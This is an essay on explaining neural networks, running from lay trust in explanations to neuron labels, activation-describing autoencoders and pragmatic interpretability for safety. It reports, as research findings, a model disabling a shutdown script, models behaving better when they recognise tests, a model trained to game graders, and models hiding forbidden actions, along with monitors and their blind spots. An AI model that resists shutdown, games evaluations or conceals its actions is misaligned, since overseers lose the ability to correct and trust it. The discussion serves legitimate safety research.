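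The effect has held up fairly well. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found it again in 2015 in experiments with 385 students, and reported that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. In 2024, Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a modest average effect that varied a lot between studies. It was stronger when the same people saw material both with and without the neuroscience.

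Mathematics can have a similar effect. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research by their abstracts. He had chosen one abstract at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, 62 percent rated the abstract with the equation higher. Among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, 46 percent did, which is about the 50 percent expected if the equation made no difference. This was one experiment with a moderate effect, and the participants were judging research rather than a decision about themselves. Still, it suggests that a bank could make its letter to Mira more impressive by including a formula she can't read.

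Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily stop people from trusting explanations they can't interpret. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Upol Ehsan and colleagues showed people robots that explained their actions in different ways. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another only announced what it was doing, and a third displayed unexplained numbers from its calculations. Participants trusted the numbers too much whether or not they had a background in AI. Those without one tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence. Many of those with one couldn't interpret the numbers either, but assumed they would be useful for finding faults later.

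Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In a 2025 study, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate. The explanations were a chatbot's reasons for its answers, not accounts of how a network works, but the result gives the Court another reason to insist on concise explanations. A long letter might leave Mira more convinced that the refusal was correct without helping her check it.

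### Predicting what the model will do

Beisbart's conditions for understanding suggest that asking people what a model will do next is a better test of their understanding than asking whether they have understood it.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran such a test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They showed people examples of a classifier's behaviour, with or without explanations, and asked them to predict its outputs for new inputs or slightly changed ones. They tested five kinds of explanation on tables of personal data and on film reviews, and collected more than 2,000 responses. Few of the explanations clearly helped. A method called LIME, which lists how much each feature pushed the output up or down, improved people's accuracy on the tables by about 11 percentage points. Showing people a similar example from the training data helped them predict the effects of changes to an input.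 People also rated the quality of the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict which ones would help them.

Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne (2022) tested counterfactual explanations, the form that the Court suggested. Their 127 participants saw decisions by a simple system that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group got counterfactual explanations, another got causal ones ("because" instead of "if only"), and a control group got none. The counterfactual group predicted the system's decisions better than the control group did, but no better than the causal group. Yet they were more satisfied with their explanations and trusted them more than the causal group did, so a court that chose between the two forms by asking people which they liked would pick counterfactuals.

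The participants also found explanations about categories, such as whether someone had eaten, easier to understand than explanations about quantities. This is a problem for credit scoring, which uses quantities almost exclusively.

Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs to be able to spot a model's mistakes, which is different from being able to predict its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who were shown a model that estimated the prices of apartments in New York. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its complete formula or only its estimates. Those who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's estimates. But when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, participants who could see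 the formula were less likely to correct it than those who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much information to deal with, and the effect weakened when a message drew attention to the apartment's unusual features.

People can at least find out that they have understood less than they thought. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, how much each feature had contributed to single predictions. The participants used these explanations to form a picture of how the whole model worked, and rated how well they understood it. Their ratings fell after the researchers tested that understanding. Mira's bank could test her in a similar way. Before she signs anything to say that she has understood the letter, it could ask her what would happen to her score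 if she moved to a better district.

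## Can descriptions in words of a network's inner workings be checked?

Mira's bank could write her a plain account of its network because it knew what each number stood for: income, missed payments, years at an address. The units inside a language model are unlabeled, and there can be millions of them, so researchers mostly have another language model describe them and must then check whether the descriptions are accurate.

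### How a unit gets its label

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and pick out the passages in which one unit is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common. This is the unit's label.
3. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and have it guess how active the unit is in each. The closer the guesses are to the real activations, the better the label scores.

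Researchers at OpenAI first automated this in 2023 for the units of GPT-2, and others then applied the method to the features that sparse autoencoders find (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

Suppose we test a unit on 1,000 passages and get these results:

| Passages about | Number | Activation in each |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 10 | 8 |
| Other voyages, or steam engines | 90 | 1 |
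| Anything else | 900 | 0 |

A model shown only the ten strongest passages will label the unit "the *Titanic*". This label misses 90 of the 100 passages in which the unit is active, and more than half of the unit's total activity (90 out of 170). It is still right about all 20 passages if we test it on those ten and ten from the last row. Even over all 1,000 passages, the correlation between the label and the activations is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. To notice the missed passages, we would have to test the label separately on weak activations.

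A label can also score well by naming something that merely accompanies the real cause. If every *Titanic* passage in our collection mentioned an iceberg, and no other passage did, "icebergs" would score as well as "the *Titanic*" until we tested both labels on a passage about icebergs in Antarctica.

### Better labels

The most thorough recent test comes from the company Goodfire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied single units, called neurons, in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote a label describing it. Given only a label, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is the easy kind of test, like ours with 20 passages, because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to.

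Two of their other tests are harder to pass by luck. In one, they switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then fed in the activations that a judge had guessed from the label. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage, counting only strong activations. In the other, a model used the labels to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A label that fits by accident would probably fail this test, since text about icebergs wouldn't activate a *Titanic* neuron much.

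Weak activations may also matter less than our example suggests. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92 percent of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

### What a part responds to and what it does

A label can correctly predict when a unit is active and still leave out what the unit does. In the bank's small network from the beginning, "active when debt is above 20,000 euros" correctly predicts when unit b is active for every applicant. The last step then multiplies b by −2. If it multiplied b by +2, the label would be the same, but heavy debt would help applicants instead of hurting them.

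Adding that b lowers the score is still not enough to explain a refusal. Someone who owes the same 30,000 euros as our refused customer but earns 60,000 has the same value of b and gets the loan, because a is 3 and the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. To explain the refusal, we need a, b, the weights that combine them and the cut-off.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated label based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's effect on the output is simple, but someone who looked only at the inputs would think it mixes unrelated topics. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in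 about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So we could know exactly what the "John" neuron responds to and what it adds, and still not know why the model gets the author of the Gospel right.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the 2023 labelling project and is now at Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It argues against a view he had helped to establish, that single neurons are mostly too muddled to study. The best-known evidence for that view was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron for lack of space. Researchers therefore trained sparse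 autoencoders to separate the features before trying to interpret anything.

Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, he says the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, while keeping its size and training data the same. He found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

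This is good evidence that InceptionV1's architecture caused its messy deep layers. When Cammarata retrained the original design, those layers were messy again, so better tools can't be the whole reason for the improvement. But this doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere. The overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured between token directions could exist even if every neuron were easy to label.

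His figures for language models are more tentative. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main job and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The 2023 project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the models, the tools and the standard have all changed since then. Cammarata warns that the share of poles with one main job depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. One of his neurons first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". I can see why someone would call that one job, but a stricter judge could count two.

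The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp replies, collected in the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

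Hilton's figure is hard to check, but even in ARC's network with 432 weights, naming several units wasn't enough to estimate the accuracy well.

In large language models, far more neurons take part in each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 to 22 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one predicted word in the largest model this way would require about 286,000 labels, plus an account of how those neurons affect each other. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of the 90 percent figure.

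Labels can be useful even when they don't amount to an explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their labels and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained for the purpose.

### From activations to sentences

While a label describes one unit across many inputs, other tools describe the state of a whole layer at a single token. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares three of them. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to list likely next tokens. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder writes a short description without being asked a question.

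Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, avoids this limit by using two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close reconstruction. Anthropic explains that researchers cannot grade the text directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes.

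The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Text can do well on this score without being readable or true. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the preceding text, and penalised the verbaliser if it drifted too far from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

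The tool has helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language long before the answer began, often before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

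In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to work out a blogger's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book, where the correct answers were known. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. So the activations contained information that the model couldn't report when asked. This doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose its next word. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

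Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes closer to testing whether a description explains the model's behavior. They showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right answer, and then one with the square next to a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to determine from the description alone whether it had. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the tool raised them much. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect description of an activation would leave out this information, which Woodward requires of an explanation.

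### Catching a fluent falsehood

Anyone with the input text can catch some errors. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described it as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors, and further training didn't make them rarer. General themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it came up again at neighbouring tokens.

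Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they now do it only briefly at the end.

Claims about what the model is doing are much harder to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description that reads, roughly, "This state responds to words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may need only the first half, so replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might barely change the score. A good reconstruction shows that the text identifies the right activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

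Bazzani and Mossing's results support this. As training went on, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book and the intermediate steps in mathematics problems, while the reconstructions kept improving.

Researchers have to change the network's internal state and see what happens to catch a false claim of this kind. Šekrst and Geld use as their example an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in finding the capital, the swap should have made no difference.

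Researchers can do something similar with a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its state mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the description into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. But perhaps adding "mouse" to the description simply makes the model more likely to write "mouse".

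A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and used the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes of the same kind, used as a control, had less effect. So the state does influence the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the experiment can't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

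The checks are weakest for hidden beliefs, the thing safety researchers most want to find. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It didn't, and it never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but a description of its internal state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly whether the model believed this, so the researchers could only check whether such descriptions were more common when the model had more reason to suspect a test. The descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, and making the tests more realistic made them rarer.

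Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern. One detail in the results gives their objection some support. The method wrongly flagged two of 50 real programming conversations as cases in which the model suspected a test, and in both the user was designing tests for AI models.

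## Which kind of explanation serves which use?

When researchers wanted to know why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, descriptions of its internal state gave them a useful lead, although such descriptions contain errors. The same descriptions couldn't show that the model has no hidden aims. How good an explanation has to be depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Here are six common uses:

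| Use | Question | Kind of account | How complete it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | Which facts about me counted, and what would have changed the result? | Counterfactuals and a plain account of the procedure | Every factor that counted, but not the internal steps |
| Repairing a fault | What can we change to remove this fault and leave the rest alone? | What makes a difference to the fault | Only the part that matters for the fault |
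| Guaranteeing a property | Does this hold for every input? | A proof | No gaps within the stated range of inputs |
| Planning a training run | What will we gain from more data or a larger model? | A law | No mechanism needed, but the law must hold at the planned scale |
| Ruling out hidden misbehaviour | Would this model do anything harmful that we haven't seen? | A mechanistic account, combined with tests | Nothing relevant left out |
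| Scientific understanding | Why do networks of this kind behave like this? | A mechanism or theory that covers many cases | Details can go, but what remains must be right |

### From contesting a decision to doing science

The Austrian credit firm's explanation to CK did not serve the first of these uses, because she couldn't tell from "equal weighting" which facts had counted against her.

Engineers can often repair a fault with a very incomplete explanation. Christopher Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which research on a model's internals led to a better model. In the oldest, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the filters in a leading image classifier responded to. The first layer had filters for very coarse and very fine patterns but few for anything in between. The filters also moved across the image in steps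 that were too large, which caused distortions in the second layer. Smaller filters and shorter steps made the classifier more accurate. To make these changes, Zeiler and Fergus didn't need to know how the later layers distinguished dog breeds.

Engineers can sometimes explain and change a model's behavior without looking inside the network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. Gemini sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that this apparent self-preservation came from conflicting instructions. Gemini couldn't follow both, and sometimes put the mathematics first. When the researchers changed the prompt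 to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They had found what made the difference, as Woodward's account requires, without learning how the network weighed the two instructions.

A guarantee requires much more. Suppose a regulator wants Mira's bank to guarantee that a higher income never lowers anybody's score. In the bank's formula, income m appears only in the term 10m, so an extra 1,000 euros a month always adds 10 points. This one-line proof covers every applicant, but we have to read the whole formula to be sure that income appears nowhere else. If the formula also contained the term −20·max(0, m − 9), anyone earning more than 9,000 euros a month would lose 10 points for each extra 1,000 euros. A test on thousands of ordinary applicants could miss this. In a large network, nobody can check all the other terms by reading them. Compact proofs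 have worked for tiny transformers, but not yet for a whole language model.

A company can plan a training run without any account of what the network computes. Engineers choose the learning rate of a large model from trials on small ones, which saves money even though researchers still disagree about why it works.

A scientific explanation can also leave out most of a network. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin studied what a language model learns when developers train it further to reason in writing before it answers. They compared the reasoning model's predictions with the original model's, token by token. The predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. Given the "Wait", the original model could continue the correction fairly well,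 so the extra training might have mostly taught the model when to use a skill it already had. To test this, the researchers let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The explanation doesn't cover how either model corrects a mistake, but it does explain what the training changed.

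### Does each group need its own level?

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the people who need explanations rather than from the uses. He follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who holds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, namely someone who doesn't know all the elements of it that matter to them. Zednik takes six roles from work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues, and matches each role with questions at Marr's three levels. A bank's loan system would have these:

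| Role | Who this is at the bank | Main question | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk who enters the figures | What does the system do? | Computational |
| Executor | The employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do that? | Computational |
| Examiner | A regulator or auditor | Why does it do that? | Computational |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why does it do that? | Computational |
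| Data-subject | A past borrower whose records the bank used in training | Why does it do that? | Computational |
| Creator | The engineer | How does it do that, and where? | Algorithmic and implementation |

"Why" has a special meaning here. We answer a why-question by saying which regularity in the world the system has picked up, and a what-question by describing which outputs it gives for which inputs. Zednik uses the probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It classified the photographs correctly only because the enemy tanks had all been under cloudy skies. A soldier who has to decide whether to fire needs to know that the network is reacting to the weather, but not which units detect clouds. So Zednik thinks many people should look at the network's environment rather than inside the network.

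Several of Zednik's own remarks make it hard to assign one level to each group. Loan applicants may want to know which country a company stores their data in, which he counts as a where-question. In his conclusion, he lists examiners among those who ask how a system works. He also sets aside differences in training and background between people in the same role, although a loan applicant may be a statistician.

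Counterfactual explanations don't fit the scheme well either. Zednik writes that EU law lets applicants ask why-questions but not what-questions, partly because the bank owns the procedures that process their data. The Court of Justice has since suggested that counterfactual explanations might be enough, but by Zednik's definitions these answer a what-question, because they describe how outputs depend on inputs. The statement "With an income of 3,500 euros, you would have got the loan" can be true even if income has nothing to do with repaying loans.

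The use someone has for an explanation seems to be a better guide to what they need than their role. Mira is a decision-subject whether she is thinking of moving or suspects discrimination, but she needs different facts in each case. She may even need facts about how the network works that she can't understand herself. Zednik allows for this when he suggests that courts could rely on expert witnesses. His matching is still a reasonable first guess about what each group will ask, which helps a company that must write documentation before anyone complains.

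### Looking for something that may not be there

Ruling out hidden misbehaviour requires showing that something is absent. Researchers have practised the easier task of finding a fault they know is there. In 2025, Anthropic had one team train a model with a secret objective: to get high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where those graders made mistakes. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it. The fourth, which could send the model messages but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. In a later automated version of this exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents could identify a planted fault without the training data if they could read descriptions of the model's activations.

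In these games, the organisers knew what the teams were looking for and could tell them whether they had found it. But if auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, they can't tell whether there is nothing to find or whether they missed something, like the extra income term in Mira's formula.

Developers therefore combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned (pursuing harmful aims in most situations) without anyone having noticed. The argument relies on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. None of this evidence gives a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it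 believes.

### How much explanation does safety work need?

Many researchers once hoped to explain neural networks completely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that in 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared their work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped the work would help explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps predict problems in models not yet built.

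In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up this goal in favour of problems with measurable benefits, partly because it was disappointed with progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had made them reconstruct activations more closely, but it had not learned what the smaller, still substantial error meant. The team learned more from practical tests, such as one showing that it had been mostly wrong to predict that a classifier built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data. Self-repair is another obstacle. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the removed part's normal contribution is hard to measure. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

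The team's main example of what partial understanding can achieve comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 percent of Anthropic's existing safety tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test", then subtracted it while the model was running. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. This simple method worked better than sparse autoencoders, even though the researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete.

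The result exposed a serious problem with the tests, but we can't treat 8 percent as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. The method only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and Google DeepMind warns that such a change can have side effects that look like the intended effect. In Lindsey's experiments, some directions stopped all mention of tests without making the model more likely to blackmail. To know which altered model behaves most like the model in real use, we would need a better explanation of what each direction does.

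Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, because each experiment gives only a little information, which may be misleading. With a proper debugger, a programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this to matter most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or only pretending to be. He also argues that future systems will differ greatly from current ones, and that developers can't predict when a safety method will stop working if they don't know why it works.

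Gao thinks that progress towards full understanding is measurable too. In 2022, researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit has over 1,500 channels, even though it leaves out the layers of ordinary units. Gao and his colleagues have explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, but only in new models they trained to have few connections. Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. He also reports that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

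A reader of Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. The person could look up only the details relevant to a particular question, but to be certain of the answer they would still have to deal with the rest of the model and show that nothing in it overturns the answer. This is a strong objection to promising certainty, but a better explanation could still make an answer more reliable. Another reader argues that a better explanation could also make a problem easier to fix. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, the model may learn to hide the problem. If they understood the cause, they could correct that instead.

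Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its priorities. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding a network's mechanisms, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proven difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Practical safety work has also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already uses monitors based on text descriptions of activations, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough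 to be the main line of defence.

In October 2026, shortly before Lindsey published this update, Cammarata argued that the outlook for understanding networks was far better than he had feared. His optimism is compatible with Lindsey's caution, because units can be easy to label even if we don't know how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

The evidence so far favours the pragmatic programme for finding and repairing faults, where a partial explanation is often enough. It gives much weaker support to the idea that partial explanations will be enough to rule out hidden misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls the ambitious programme one bet among several and doesn't claim that it should stop. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

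### Can usefulness be the criterion?

Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious research by its payoff on practical tasks, but a tool can have a large payoff without explaining anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that asks Claude after each response whether the conversation is potentially harmful. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason for each assessment, but catching misuse this way doesn't require knowing how the network arrives at the assessment. If the monitor began to miss a new kind of attack, however, engineers couldn't learn why from its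 past success.

Some explanations are of no use to anyone. Work by He and colleagues explains why one unit of a modular-addition network ends up with a particular frequency rather than another, and no engineer needs to know this. Other explanations become useful later. Potts mentions induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Their discovery later helped researchers design better versions of a different type of network. The account of induction heads was no truer after that, so its usefulness can't be what made it an explanation.

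Google DeepMind's proposal makes more sense as a way to test explanations than as a way to define them. The practical task can be just a prediction that could turn out false, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving its users. A test of this kind supported the idea that reasoning models mainly learn when to backtrack.

Even then, researchers can choose the wrong task. A lie detector that reacts to phrases like "I should lie now" could do very well on a collection of clumsy lies and miss every careful one. Google DeepMind gives this example itself and advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that this advice doesn't specify who should look, when or how, so a task could stop measuring what matters without anybody noticing. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if a study of a model's internals has to beat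 methods that take less work, researchers will keep whatever does, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before working them out. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree about which research to fund. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years has good reason to prefer work that will be useful sooner, but that is no reason to think that a useful account of a network is true.
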